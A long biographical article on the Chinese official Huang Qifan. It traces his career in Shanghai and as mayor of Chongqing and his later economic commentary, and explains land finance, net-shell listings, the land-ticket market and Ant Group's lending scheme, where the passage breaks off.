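# Huang Qifan: Shanghai official, mayor of Chongqing and economic commentator

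## From a coking plant to Shanghai's economic administration, 1968–2001

Huang Qifan (born May 1952) is a Chinese politician and economic commentator. He worked in Shanghai for 33 years, then helped govern Chongqing for 15, serving as mayor from 2010 to 2016. After leaving office, he became one of the country's best-known lecturers on economic policy. Xinhua's *Former Chongqing mayor Huang Qifan under probe* (2026) reported that China's anti-corruption bodies announced on 13 October 2026 that they were investigating him for suspected severe violations of party discipline and the law.

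### Who runs a Chinese city, and how it pays its way

Shanghai and Chongqing are two of China's four direct-administered municipalities, along with Beijing and Tianjin. These cities have the rank of a province and answer directly to the central government. Officials throughout their administrations rank accordingly, so a bureau chief in Shanghai has the same rank as a department head in a provincial government.

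Each of these cities has two leaders. The mayor runs the government, including its budget, departments and city-owned companies. The party secretary, who outranks the mayor, heads the local Communist Party committee, which sets the political line and has the larger say over appointments. The mayor normally sits on that committee as a deputy secretary. For example, China Vitae, an online database of officials' careers, lists Huang Ju as mayor of Shanghai from 1991 to 1995 and as its party secretary from 1994 to 2002, with a seat on the national Politburo. It lists the next mayor, Xu Kuangdi, as serving from 1995 to 2001 and as a deputy secretary throughout those years. The party committee and the city government have separate staffs, and Huang Qifan would work for both.

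Land finance means paying for public works by selling, or borrowing against, rights to use state-owned land. The state owns all urban land in China, but since a constitutional amendment in 1988 local governments have been able to sell the right to use a plot for a term of decades. Two changes in 1994 pushed cities to do this on a large scale. A tax reform moved much of the revenue to Beijing but left local governments responsible for most of the spending, and a new budget law barred them from issuing bonds on their own authority. Local governments kept the income from land, so a city that needed a bridge could sell leases, or have a company it owned (a local government financing vehicle) borrow from a bank with land as security.

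Huang himself later complained about the results. *重庆原市长黄奇帆被查，已退休10年，1个月前曾公开露面* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarises ten imbalances he saw in the property market, including land auctions that help drive up prices and a tax system that depends heavily on real estate.

Shanghai was short of money well before 1994. In *大思路*, an essay written as the city planned for the 1990s, 蔡 blamed a decade of relative decline on a heavy fiscal burden and late reform. Between 1978 and 1988 Shanghai's share of national industrial output fell from 13.0% to 6.0%, and its share of exports from 29.7% to 9.7%. Housing, transport and telephones had fallen badly behind. According to the South China Morning Post's *Reversal of fortunes*, traffic in 1989 had brought the city almost to a standstill, and commuters complained of two-hour journeys to work. 蔡 also observed that Shanghai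 could not make full use of the advantage its location gave its land, which the city would attempt to do in Pudong.

### From the coke ovens to the Economic Commission

Huang started work in September 1968, at 16, in the coke-oven shop of the Shanghai Coking Plant. The Cultural Revolution had suspended normal university admissions, and the colleges that reopened in the early 1970s admitted workers recommended by their workplaces. Huang entered the Shanghai Mechanical College in 1974. The official CV in Xinhua's *重庆原市长黄奇帆被查* (2026) lists his course as an "ordinary university class", the label for courses of that kind, alongside a later master's degree in business administration. He joined the Communist Party in March 1976 and returned to the plant after graduating.

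There he rose from technician to engineer and, in 1983, to deputy manager. The fullest account of his next posts is *黄奇帆被查前，突传其主讲活动取消* (2026), in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊). He became a liaison officer in the municipal party committee's rectification office, which was part of a national campaign to screen party members after the Cultural Revolution. He then served as deputy head of the planning office in the city's Economic Commission, which oversaw industry, and as director of its economic information centre. The directorship carried deputy-bureau rank, so he was already a fairly senior official before Pudong opened.

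This explains why sources disagree about when his political career began:

- 1983 comes from South China Morning Post's *End of an era for mayor who survived Bo Xilai scandal*, which has him joining the party committee's staff in the same year as his promotion at the plant.
- 1990 comes from the profile on the website of the World Economic Forum, which opens its list of posts with "After 1990" and puts the Pudong Development Office first.
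- 1993 is simply the earliest post in his entry at China Vitae, the deputy directorship of the Pudong New Area's administrative committee.

The first date is when he moved from factory management to party work, and it is the best answer to the question as people usually mean it. The other two are starting points used in short biographies.

In the early 1990s he was deputy director of the Pudong Development Office, the city's first agency for the district. In 1993 he became a deputy director of the administrative committee that governed the new area, which raised him to full bureau rank. About a year later, in 1994, he moved to the party's municipal committee as head of its policy research office, which drafts policy papers for the party leadership, and as one of the committee's deputy secretaries-general. A deputy secretary-general is a senior staff officer who coordinates departments on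 a leader's behalf. The post ranks below deputy secretary, though the English titles look alike, and the Boao Forum for Asia's *HUANG Qifan黄奇帆* (2015) mislabels his later government job as "Deputy Secretary".

He kept his post at the research office until 1995, when he also became a deputy secretary-general of the city government. China Vitae dates his directorship of the Economic Commission from 1995, but 中国新闻周刊 mentions it only from April 1998, when he gave up his party staff job. The later date is probably right, because 中国新闻周刊 gives a month and a matching change of duties, while China Vitae lists several posts under the same years. He studied at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai in 1998 and 1999, and kept both government posts until October 2001.

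Huang may also have been seconded to the party's General Office, which manages the national leadership's papers and daily business, but the evidence is thin. *黄奇帆落马* (2026), from the Chinese business news group Caixin, reports the secondment without giving dates or duties. 金融界's *黄奇帆终被查* (2026) has the same claim a day later in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation, and the official biographies don't mention the secondment. Caixin is a careful outlet and may well be right. If so, Huang had worked close to the national leadership before he held a provincial-level post.

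### Starting Pudong with little cash

Pudong lies across the Huangpu River from the old city centre. In 1990 much of it was farmland, and building offices or factories there first required compensating the farmers and laying roads, drains and power lines. Shanghai did not have the money for this, but it had the authority to grant land rights, and it turned those rights into a company's capital.

The sums below are invented round numbers, for illustration only.

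1. The city's finance bureau writes a cheque for 100 million yuan to a development company that the city owns. This is the company's capital.
2. The company passes the cheque to the land bureau and receives the right to use one square kilometre of land, at 100 yuan per square metre.
3. The land bureau returns the money to the finance bureau. The treasury is back where it began, and the company has an asset worth 100 million yuan on its books.
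4. The company mortgages the land to a bank for 50 million yuan. It spends this on compensation, roads and pipes for the first quarter of the site, 250,000 square metres.
5. Streets and green space take 100,000 of those square metres. The company leases out the remaining 150,000 at 600 yuan each and collects 90 million yuan.
6. It repays the bank 55 million yuan, interest included, and has 35 million left for the second quarter of the site. This time it needs to borrow only 15 million.

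The first three steps produce no money at all. They produce a balance sheet, and a company with a balance sheet can borrow or bring in partners, which a bare government office could not easily do. The 100 million yuan is also a figure that the city has agreed with itself, being on both sides of the sale. Nobody tests it until an outsider signs a lease in step 5, and the whole scheme hangs on that price. At 300 yuan per square metre instead of 600, the company collects 45 million yuan and cannot pay the bank its 55 million. Either the bank takes the loss, or the city finds real money after all. (Huang's later advice on the property market included taking borrowed money out of land purchases by developers. That is a different transaction, but the danger is much the same.)

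In *浦东新区开发开放研究*, published in a Shanghai economics journal, 杨 and 周 (1995) reviewed the first five years of Pudong's development. They reported 25 billion yuan of infrastructure investment, nearly as much as the district's entire output in 1994, and 15 square kilometres of developed land in the four main zones. The district had attracted 2,663 foreign-funded firms and more than 3,800 firms from elsewhere in China, and its output had grown by an average of 22% a year since 1989. The foreign firms had signed contracts to invest 6 billion dollars, though the amount that actually arrived may have been smaller. These totals also don't separate the results of the land method from those of other funding and national policy.

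National policy mattered a great deal. In early 1992 Deng Xiaoping said on his southern tour that Pudong should have opened years earlier, as Shenzhen had, and that its development concerned the whole Yangtze basin. That October the party leader, Jiang Zemin, told the party congress that Pudong would lead the opening of the cities along the river. Investors considering a lease on undeveloped land there now knew that the central leadership had publicly committed itself to Pudong, an assurance few later imitators of the method could offer.

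People far above Huang decided to open Pudong and gave the promises that made its land attractive. The biographies show that he held two deputy posts in the agencies that carried out the project, the second for about a year. Caixin describes his part in Pudong as deep, and the South China Morning Post links his Shanghai work to the creation of the financial district, but neither names a decision he took or a scheme he designed. Caixin's *资深财金技术官僚黄奇帆被查 一位政坛不倒翁的跌宕之路* (2026) goes further and calls him the first practitioner of the model that joins land revenue to finance. That description comes in a sentence about Chongqing, where he had far more authority and where city-owned investment companies did the borrowing, so it is not evidence that he invented the treasury cheque. More likely, he learned the method as one of several officials who ran it, and was unusually quick to see its other uses.

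### Net-shell restructuring

The other technique people associate with Huang also raises capital from something a government can grant, in this case a stock exchange listing.

In the 1990s the Chinese authorities rationed new listings by quota, so a good company could wait years to list while bad companies kept their places. *启动退市 从水仙开始* (李, 2008), a China Securities Journal interview with a Shanghai exchange official, compares the market of that time to a pool with an inlet and no outlet. The exchanges had opened before China had a company law. When the law came, it named four situations in which a firm's shares should stop trading, but its terms were too general to apply with confidence. The securities regulator issued its first delisting order in February 2001, and two months later Narcissus, a firm with four straight years of losses, became the first company to leave the market. For nearly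 all of Huang's time in Shanghai's economic administration, a failing company could therefore keep its listing, which was valuable because new ones were scarce.

Investors call such a company a shell. Yicai's *A股“净壳股”揭秘 11股上榜* (2026) describes a shell as a listed firm with a low market value, a weak main business and poor finances. To count as a "net" shell in its search, a firm also needed debts below 20% of assets, because a buyer wants the listing without the creditors. Net-shell restructuring deliberately produces a shell with little debt.

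Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listed textile mill has assets worth 200 million yuan and debts of 300 million. Its parent, a textile group owned by the city, takes over all the assets and debts, leaving the listed company with only its shareholders and a stock code. A healthy property firm then pays the parent 80 million yuan for its controlling stake and moves its own business into the empty company. The property firm gets a listing without the wait, and the small shareholders own part of a working business. The parent took on debts that exceeded the assets by 100 million yuan and received 80 million, so it is 20 million short and also has to look after the mill's workers. Restructuring of this kind moves a loss to whoever is best able to carry it or least able to refuse it. Such deals are much easier when one authority backs both the parent and the buyer, as a Chinese city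 government often did, and the Economic Commission was well placed to bring the parties together.

金融界 credits Huang with the idea of the net-shell acquisition, but it names no Shanghai company, and the restructurings it says he personally took part in date from his Chongqing years. The headline of a December 2016 profile in the newspaper China Business Journal described him as having a reputation as an expert operator of net-shell listings in Shanghai. Without a named company and its accounts, nobody can check the most important question about any of these deals, which is who ended up with the debts.

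In October 2001 Huang left for Chongqing as a vice-mayor. He was 49, and had never held a post of that rank.

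## How he financed and industrialised Chongqing, 2001–2016

Huang spent his first eight years in Chongqing as a vice-mayor, in charge of the city's finances for most of that time. He became acting mayor on 30 November 2009, and the municipal people's congress elected him mayor in January 2010. He left office at the end of December 2016. As mayor he also led the party committee of the State Assets Commission, which owns Chongqing's public companies, so he oversaw both the government and the firms that borrowed for it.

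Chongqing is a municipality with roughly the area of Austria. In 2009, some 23 million of its 33 million people were registered as peasants. The central government had separated it from Sichuan province in 1997, partly to handle the resettlement of people displaced by the Three Gorges reservoir. In *Investment and Financing Mode and Mechanism Adopted by State-owned Investment Groups* (2007), an article based on a talk at the World Bank, Huang put the municipality's 1997 revenue at 5.5 billion yuan and said that 36% of the lending by its financial institutions had gone bad.

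### The eight investment companies

In 2002 Chongqing set up eight local government financing vehicles, each with its own line of work: expressways, ordinary highways, city roads and bridges, urban rail, energy, land and housing, water supply, and reservoirs and irrigation. Huang's article lists what the city put in to make them creditworthy:

- Money from central government bonds. About 20 billion yuan had been spread over hundreds of projects in 40 districts and counties. The city gathered it up as capital for the companies, which borrowed about as much again on the strength of it.
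- Fees. Tolls worth some 600 million yuan a year went to the city roads company, and road maintenance fees to the expressway company.
- Land. Two of the companies could hold land in reserve for the city, and had over 100,000 mu of it by the time Huang wrote. (Fifteen mu make a hectare.)
- Existing public works, including more than 10 billion yuan's worth of roads, bridges and water plants.
- Tax refunds of several hundred million yuan a year.

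Chongqing used the Pudong method with more kinds of collateral. In *Chongqing*, the historian Philip Huang (2011) gives an example from the head of the State Assets Commission. Beijing provided 10 billion yuan for 16 sewage plants, on condition that Chongqing found the other 10 billion. The city government did not have the money and could not borrow it, so one of its companies got a bank loan by mortgaging land.

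The companies' assets rose from 33.9 billion yuan in September 2003 to 150.2 billion at the end of 2005. Much of the increase must have come from the city transferring its own property to them, but they were also building. In 2005 they and Yufu, a ninth company described below, invested 28 billion yuan, 14% of all fixed investment in Chongqing.

Huang knew that this could get out of control, so he set rules. The city would not guarantee the companies' loans, the companies would not guarantee each other's, and money earmarked for one purpose would not go to another. Each company was to keep its liabilities at around half its assets, keep enough cash coming in to meet its payments, and take on a project only when it knew where the money would come from. If the government assigned work without funding, the company could object. As evidence of restraint, Huang wrote in his article that banks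 had offered the eight companies 260 billion yuan of credit and the companies had drawn about 80 billion.

The World Bank's *The Urban Development Investment Corporations (UDICs) in Chongqing, China* (2010) judged these rules ahead of those in most Chinese cities, but found the practice much looser. The companies generally borrowed with direct or indirect support from the city budget. They were better at building things than at earning money from them, and the city tended to give unprofitable projects to profitable companies. A transport commission borrowed from the China Development Bank and lent the money to the expressway company, which could then count this debt as capital towards the share of a project that it had to fund itself. At the end of 2006 the eight companies had liabilities of 115.8 billion yuan, or 60% of their 191.9 billion yuan in assets, already above Huang's target.

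The rating agency Standard & Poor's examined the expressway company for the same report and found high debt and weak liquidity, balanced by strong government support. A banker reading that would reasonably conclude that the city backed the loan, regardless of the rule.

### Yufu and the bad loans

Chongqing's older state firms owed money they could not repay. According to Philip Huang, a new city-owned company called Yufu bought the bad loans of 1,160 of them from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China in 2003. The loans had a face value of 15.7 billion yuan, and Yufu paid 22.5% of that, about 3.5 billion.

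Huang Qifan reckoned that the bank would otherwise have recovered about 5%, or less than 0.8 billion yuan. Yufu paid four times as much, probably because the city owned both Yufu and the debtors. Unlike a bank, the city could merge the firms, close them or move them, and then rezone their land.

Chongqing Steel's site shows how valuable land could be. In 2007 Yufu bought the mill's 7,500 mu of land for 7.5 billion yuan, which paid for the mill to move out of the city. Philip Huang reports that the site was worth 42 billion yuan at the height of the market. The city would have had to find developers willing to pay that valuation, but even half as much would have left a large profit.

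The bank, which belonged to the central government, still bore the loss on the original loans, giving up about 12 billion yuan of face value. Philip Huang thinks Chongqing got approval for the deal, and such good terms, partly because of its rank and connections in Beijing. An ordinary provincial city could set up a similar company more easily than it could get a similar discount.

The same approach saved Southwest Securities, a local brokerage. Of its 3.7 billion yuan in assets, 3.3 billion were reportedly bad or disputed claims, of which about a third were company funds put to illicit uses, another third had been embezzled or stolen, and the rest were tied up in lawsuits. At the end of 2004 it had 3 million yuan in cash and cost 25 million a year to run. Letting it fail would have hurt its customers, and a plain bailout might have left the old management in place. Under Huang, the city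 took it over and reorganised it as a state-owned firm.

### The land ticket

China's government wants to keep at least 1.8 billion mu of farmland, and limits how much land each locality may build on in a year. In 2005 the land ministry began letting localities exceed that limit if they turned an equal area of rural building land back into fields. Chongqing added a market for the resulting building quotas. The exchange opened on 5 December 2008, according to an earlier Chinese article by the political scientist Cui Zhiyuan. It meant that turning a house plot in distant hills back into fields could supply the quota for a tower block in the city.

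A family of three giving up its house would typically have a plot of 0.78 mu, about 520 square metres, based on Philip Huang's figure of 0.26 mu per person. The costs and minimum price below come from a 2019 notice by Chongqing's planning bureau, issued after Huang Qifan had left as mayor.

1. A contractor demolishes the house and makes the ground fit for crops. At 37,000 yuan per mu, including finance and administration, this costs about 29,000 yuan.
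2. Officials inspect the new field and certify it. The resulting land ticket (*dipiao*) is a quota for 0.78 mu of urban building land. It gives no right to any particular piece of ground.
3. The exchange auctions the ticket for at least 178,000 yuan per mu, or about 139,000 yuan.
4. The developer who wins it must still buy the rights to an actual site in the city.
5. After costs, 110,000 yuan remains. Public Radio East reports that the villager gets 85% and the government 15%. If that division applies after costs, the family receives about 93,000 yuan.

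Around 2011 rural house plots sold outside the exchange for about 11,000 yuan per mu, so this family would have received less than 9,000 yuan. Tickets then sold for about 100,000 yuan per mu, and a little later for 150,000 to 200,000, according to *Partial Intimations of the Coming Whole* (Cui, 2011). *"Dipiao", Chinese Approach to Transfer of Land Development Rights* (Chen, Yu and Choguill, 2020), which assesses the scheme favourably, reports that by May 2016 the exchange had sold tickets for 11,800 hectares for a total of 35.34 billion yuan. That is an average of about 200,000 yuan per mu.

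These prices depend on there being buyers, and in the early years the Chongqing government itself bought about half the tickets. After the property market fell, developers lost interest, but the minimum price kept tickets expensive. By the end of 2023, about three tickets were on offer for every one that buyers wanted. When tickets don't sell, a family that has already lost its house has to wait for its money. Farmers' online complaints are more often about slow payment than about the amount.

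Wang, Liu and Zeng, in *Analysis on Land Ticket Transaction System of Chongqing Municipality*, object to the whole arrangement as a way for the city to exploit the countryside. Mi Xuming and Dai Dan, two economists at Shenzhen University, treated the reform as a natural experiment and found, using data from 2000 to 2017, that it helped industry and services grow. Both could be right, since the towns could grow faster even if the family did not get a fair price. The family sells only once, while the developer's site may go on rising in value. Still, for a household far from any city, the realistic alternative was a price about a tenth as high.

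### HP's orders and Foxconn's factory

The first three methods raised money or provided land. The laptop cluster was meant to create jobs in Chongqing, and it depended much more on Huang's skill as a salesman.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced a Chongqing plant in 2008 to make computers for the Chinese market. Huang Qifan wanted its export production too and, according to Philip Huang, went to the company's headquarters to ask for it. HP's suppliers shipped parts to the coast, where factories assembled them and shipped the laptops out again, so the objection was that moving to Chongqing would add 2,000 kilometres in each direction. Huang Qifan proposed making the parts in Chongqing as well, which would remove the inbound journey. He offered to find the manufacturers if HP would promise orders for 20 million laptops a year.

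He then took the promise to Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese site, he visited Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, on 9 February 2009 and offered him HP's orders in return for a factory. HP and Foxconn signed for their Chongqing base on 4 August 2009 (Philip Huang says 8 August). Two more Taiwanese manufacturers followed, Inventec on 26 December and Quanta on 18 January 2010, and HP's first Chongqing laptop came off the line on 26 January. Each side had been waiting for the other, so Huang got a conditional commitment from one and used it to persuade the next.

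To ship goods out, Chongqing arranged for customs officers to clear them in the city before they went by rail to a port in Shenzhen, and it negotiated a railway route to Europe through Kazakhstan and Russia. In May 2011 Huang reported that trains were making the trip in 12 days.

The published output figures from this period are projections of 20 million laptops in the first year, 40 million in the second and 80 million a year after that. Huang had told HP that the world bought about 160 million laptops a year and might eventually buy 300 million, so the plan was for Chongqing to make between a quarter and a half of them. In 2016, the South China Morning Post counted the electronics industry among his main achievements because it made Chongqing less dependent on coal and steel.

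Few details of the incentives Chongqing gave HP and Foxconn are public, but Philip Huang describes a comparable deal with the carmaker Chang'an, which had already signed a preliminary agreement with Beijing. Huang Qifan offered Chang'an 10,000 mu of land at 50,000 yuan per mu. The city took in 0.5 billion yuan from the deal and spent at least 2 to 3 billion on roads, power and water for the land. Chang'an dropped Beijing and raised its planned investment in Chongqing from 2.5 billion yuan to 35 billion. The city could hope to recover the difference through taxes and the smaller firms that gather around a large one, but it would not know for years whether it had. In the meantime it had to cover the gap, most likely by selling other land at a higher price.

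### Growth, debt and the quarrel over the model

Chongqing's economy grew by an average of 11% a year from 2001 to 2006, by the World Bank's figures, when the national economy was growing by 9% to 10%. In the first three quarters of 2016 it grew by 10.7%, the fastest rate of any province-level region, against 6.7% nationally. Its lead therefore widened from one or two percentage points in Huang's early years to four in 2016, as the rest of the country slowed.

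Much of the growth came from construction. According to Huang's own figures, fixed investment in 2005 was 200.6 billion yuan in an economy of 306.9 billion, and bank loans provided 42% of the money. Spending on a bridge counts towards output in the year the bridge is built, even if it never earns enough to repay the loan.

The political scientist Victor Shih estimated that Chongqing's local government, its state firms and state-owned developers together owed 1 trillion yuan at the end of 2011, about equal to Chongqing's output that year. He gave the figure in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in China Herald's *Chongqing's wealth based on sky-high debts* (2012). The estimate was rough and covered far more than the eight companies, but official figures left out many of these borrowers.

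The model's admirers focused mainly on the city's assets. Huang liked to say that Chongqing had three sources of finance: the ordinary budget, land sales, and the earnings and rising value of state-owned assets. Cui compared this "third finance" to the ideas of James Meade, a British economist who wanted governments to get part of their income from property they owned, so that they could tax less. Cui pointed out that Chongqing's public assets had grown from 170 billion yuan in 2002 to 1,386 billion in mid-2011, while the private sector's share of the economy had also grown, from 38.8% to 61.2%. There was no sign in these figures that state companies were crowding out private business.

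Cui was then on leave from his university and working as an assistant director of Chongqing's State Assets Commission. In the passage he cites, Meade warns that public assets give a false picture unless one subtracts public debt, but Cui does not subtract Chongqing's debts from its 1,386 billion yuan of public assets. Subtracting Shih's estimate of the debts would cancel most of that sum, although the two totals do not cover exactly the same organisations.

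Land sales brought Chongqing 0.2 billion yuan in 2001 and 98 billion in 2010. Most of the increase must have come from selling more land in a booming market, after the city had built up a reserve instead of letting developers have it early and cheaply. Cui links the rise to Huang's decision to set the city's base price for each class of land 10 yuan above that of Chengdu, the capital of neighbouring Sichuan, but the best residential land had a base price of 590 yuan per square metre in 2002, so an extra 10 yuan made little difference.

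Philip Huang made a more careful case. He accepted that land finance could not last forever, but thought it could last another decade or two. The city had 300,000 mu in reserve and was using 30,000 a year, and land tickets would supply more. Homes cost 6,000 to 7,000 yuan per square metre, compared with 30,000 or more in central Shanghai and Beijing, so prices had less room to fall. He also stressed that Chongqing was using the money to build 40 million square metres of cheap rental housing, mostly for migrant workers, and to give millions of them urban registration. These were real benefits that critics of the debt often overlooked. But he based his forecast on the supply of land, and the city ran out of buyers first.

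By 2024 Chongqing was trying to take some of its financing vehicles off the government's books, although Huang's rules had supposedly kept company and government apart since 2003. Caixin Global's *Local Governments Ditch Financing Vehicles to Offload Hidden Debt* (2024) describes the steps: pay off the debt the government is hiding in the company, declare the company independent, and move its remaining liabilities to other firms, if the creditors agree. Matthews's *A Bridge Too Far* (2025) reports that in August 2024 officials in Bishan, a district of Chongqing, resolved to "smash pots and sell iron" to deal with their debts. Huang left behind a city used to borrowing against land, but it would be unfair to blame him for all of this, because he had been gone for nearly eight years and a district's borrowing is not the same as that of the eight companies.

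Caixin judged in October 2026 that Huang had been quite innovative in developing Chongqing's economy, but that the hidden dangers from that time had since become risks. Debt that depended on land prices fits that description, and the online lenders that registered in Chongqing while he was mayor, including Ant's, may too.

### How much was his

In *Bo Xilai and the Chongqing Model*, written in 2009, Bo Zhiyue and Chen Gang argue that the model developed gradually under two party secretaries who preceded Bo Xilai, Huang Zhendong and Wang Yang, with significant contributions from the mayor, Wang Hongju, and from Huang Qifan as vice-mayor. They expected Bo Xilai, who became party secretary in late 2007 and later fell from power, to benefit from it. Philip Huang gives Bo Xilai more credit, at least for putting housing and welfare at the centre of policy.

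The central government helped Chongqing a great deal. It gave the city its rank, sent the bond money that became the companies' first capital, and chose the city in 2007 as a testing ground for integrating town and countryside. Huang Zhendong had been the national minister of communications, and the World Bank says he played a key role in getting approval for 2,000 kilometres of expressway. Huang Qifan, a vice-mayor from Shanghai, could hardly have done that alone. With this much help, Chongqing's economy would probably have grown faster than the national average under any competent government.

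Huang's personal role is clearest in the laptop deal, where the accounts describe him making the visits and offers himself, and in the design of the eight companies and their debt rules, which he explained in detail under his own name. He also directed Yufu's purchase and the rescue of Southwest Securities. His role in the land ticket is less clear, because the ministry supplied the principle and it is uncertain which parts of Chongqing's market were his idea. He served under six party secretaries, any of whom could presumably have stopped these schemes, but none did. By 2016 he had been running the city's economy for longer than any of them had led the city.

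## Legislator, think-tank official, lecturer and author, 2017–2026

Huang left Chongqing at 64, a few months short of the usual retirement age for an official of his rank. According to China Vitae, he became a vice chairman of the NPC Financial and Economic Affairs Committee on 24 February 2017. The committee reviews the national budget, the annual plan and economic bills before the legislature votes on them. It can question ministries and suggest changes, but a vice chairman, one of several, runs no department and controls no spending. Huang held the post for about a year and retired in 2018.

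That October he became a vice chairman of CCIEE, a think tank where retired ministers and provincial leaders advise on economic policy. Caixin lists this as a former post but does not say when he left it. He still held three others when the investigation began in October 2026. He was a distinguished professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and an academic adviser to the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank for financial officials, bankers and economists. He was also executive vice chairman of the academic committee at the China Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy, which is a separate body from CCIEE. (Chinese reports often shorten the last title, making him sound like a head of the whole institute.)

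These were advisory and teaching posts, and he used them to lecture and write. His main books are:

- *Structural Reform* (结构性改革, 2020), on the Chinese economy's problems and his remedies.
- *Analysis and Thinking* (分析与思考, 2020), his economics lectures at Fudan.
- *Strategy and Path* (战略与路径, 2022), twelve more lectures.
- *The Digital Economy* (数字经济, 2022), written with Zhu Yan, a Tsinghua University professor, and Shao Ping, a former bank president.

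### Housing: ten imbalances and five remedies

Huang set out ten imbalances in the property market in 2017, soon after leaving Chongqing. According to 金融界's summary, too little land was available for housing, and auctions kept raising its price. Property also drew investment away from the rest of the economy, took up too much bank lending and supplied too much of the government's tax revenue. Homes cost too much relative to incomes, and developers built nearly all of them for sale rather than rent. The last three imbalances were the structure of the industry, disorderly selling and officials' poor management of the market.

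Most of these follow from land finance, under which a city earns more by releasing land slowly and selling to the highest bidder. Developers borrow to win the auction, then need to sell the flats at high prices to repay the banks. Households also borrow to buy the flats, so banks end up lending against the same plot twice.

His five remedies would act at different points in this chain:

1. The supply of building land should follow a city's population and industry, so that growing cities get more.
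2. Laws should fix how officials manage land, and limit auction prices.
3. Developers should buy land with their own money. Regulators should watch developers' debts, and banks should check mortgage applicants more strictly.
4. The government should introduce a property tax and let households deduct mortgage payments from income tax.
5. The state should guarantee public rental housing, and changes in financing should encourage developers to rent out more homes.

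Huang's five remedies do not replace the income a city would lose during the transition. A limit on auction prices cuts that income at once, while a property tax takes years to build up. Under Huang, Chongqing was one of the two cities to begin testing a property tax in 2011, but it continued to depend on land sales. Still, his diagnosis was sound, and he gave it several years before the big developers began to default.

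By November 2023 he was more worried about falling prices. Caixin's *China Should Avoid a Real Estate ‘Hard Landing,’ Former Chongqing Mayor Says* (2023) reports that he defined a hard landing as a 30–50% drop in home prices, land auction prices and home sales. Sales had arguably fallen that far already, since the floor area of new property sold nationally fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2023. He wanted the government to build affordable housing and raise people's incomes. Asia Business Daily's *China's Real Estate Debt Pressures Household Livelihood Income... Need for Social Housing* adds that he called for doubling the size of the middle class and for measures to encourage car buying.

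### The stock market: which reform comes first

When share prices collapsed in 2015, a rumour spread that Huang, then still mayor, would take over the national securities regulator. According to 金融界, people hoped this would restore investors' confidence, but he was not appointed.

Huang's best-known argument about the stock market was that two other reforms should come before the registration system for listing companies. Officials used to decide which companies could list. Under the registration system, which China introduced on one Shanghai board in 2019 and extended to the whole market in 2023, a company discloses its finances and investors decide what it is worth. Huang wanted the government first to build a well-regulated market with several tiers, then to open more channels for long-term money to enter shares. Registration could follow once investors had confidence. He compared the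 reforms to a hand of cards, which a player can lose by playing good cards in the wrong order.

He also wanted severe punishments in place before registration. In the United States, he said, executives who falsify accounts risk prison and financial ruin, and the firms that help them can be banned from the market for life. China was moving to registration without comparable penalties, and had dropped a rule that made large and strategic shareholders keep their shares for three years. Owners who could sell quickly wanted the highest possible opening price. Brokers and law firms also wanted a high price because they took about 1% of the money a company raised.

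Suppose the sellers push a share's price from 50 times annual earnings to 70. The company raises 40% more, the advisers earn 40% more, and the buyers pay for it. Prison sentences would not prevent this, since an optimistic price is not fraud. The three-year rule would do more, because an owner who has to wait gains little from a high price on the first day. Huang was therefore describing two problems, false accounts and overpricing, and his case for harsh penalties answers only the first. (A slower move to registration would also have kept shell companies valuable.)

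His interest in shares came partly from his worry about debt. In *Beware of Risky Financial Innovation*, Huang (2018) pointed out that equity supplied only 10% of new financing in China and debt the other 90%. He wanted to reduce total debt from almost 250% of GDP to around 200% without causing a depression or inflation that would erode people's savings. As a sign of excessive debt, he cited China's money supply, which he put at 2.1 times GDP, compared with 0.9 times in America. This evidence was weaker than it sounded, because by his own figures the two countries had about the same total debt relative to GDP. Chinese households keep more of their savings in bank deposits, which count as money.

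In 2026 he was still arguing for equity financing. He told a capital-markets forum that reform needed two wheels: listed companies and brokers, and a way for every business, listed or not, to raise share capital.

### Migrant workers, trade and technology

China's household registration system ties many public services to the place where a person is registered, which for most migrant workers is a village. In 2018 Huang argued that this also shortened their working lives. Migrants tended to go home at about 45, while city workers carried on until 60, so a migrant who started at 20 would work 25 years in the city instead of 40. He concluded that giving migrants urban registration, as Chongqing had done for millions, would add labour to the economy without more births. Registration would probably extend the city careers of people who leave because their children cannot get a school place or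 because they have no city pension, but it would do less for workers such as bricklayers whom employers turn away at 50.

He made his most specific proposals on trade at a Tsinghua University finance forum on 19 May 2026. He said China's surplus had grown because its manufacturers had spent more than a decade moving up to better products, not because of short-term policy. He thought a surplus of 2–3% of GDP was sustainable. The goods surplus in 2025 was about 6%, so this would mean cutting it by at least half.

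To achieve this, he suggested letting the yuan rise by 0.1 or 0.2 a year against the dollar, or 15–20% in ten years. That would make imports cheaper and give exporters time to adjust. He also proposed five to ten more days of paid holiday a year, since people on holiday spend more. Both measures would help, but they are mild. If the yuan gains 1.5–2% a year and Chinese factories cut their costs at the same rate, as they often have, exports become no more expensive abroad.

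When discussing technology, Huang mostly tried to identify the next big industries. CCAS's *Fudan University Professor Identifies Opportunities for China's Economy in Next 20-30 Years*, a note by an Indian research centre, covers a June 2022 speech in which he named five products that could each create a trillion-dollar market, including driverless electric cars, home robots, and virtual and augmented reality headsets. In *The Digital Economy*, published the same year, he and his co-authors expected the larger gains to come from connecting factories and supply chains, since shopping and payment apps had already reached most consumers. Huang liked to explain how the technologies fit together by comparing them to a body, with networks as the nerves, cloud computing as the spine and artificial intelligence as the brain, although the comparison doesn't help a factory owner decide which of them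 are worth paying for.

### Ant's 3 billion yuan

Huang's most famous calculation concerns Ant Group, a company he had let into Chongqing. Ant, which runs the payment app Alipay, offered shoppers credit through Huabei and cash loans through Jiebei, using two microlenders registered in the city.

According to FintecDaily, a Chinese financial technology site, Huang said Ant came to him around 2013 after failing to get licences elsewhere. He set five conditions. The lenders had to put in their own capital, take no high-interest deposits from the public, raise money only in permitted ways, lend for real purchases, and use their data to control risk. Ant agreed, and the city approved the licences.

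A microlender could not borrow much. China Daily puts the limit at roughly one to three times capital, compared with ten times for a consumer finance company. Huang's point was that Ant had found a way round this. The technology site HackerNoon gives his figures:

1. The lender has 3 billion yuan of capital and borrows 6 billion from banks, which is within the limit. It now has 9 billion to lend.
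2. It lends the 9 billion to shoppers.
3. It bundles these loans into asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors out of the shoppers' repayments, and sells them for 9 billion.
4. The loans have left its books and the cash has come back, so it lends the 9 billion again.
5. After 40 rounds it has lent 360 billion yuan, or 120 times its capital.

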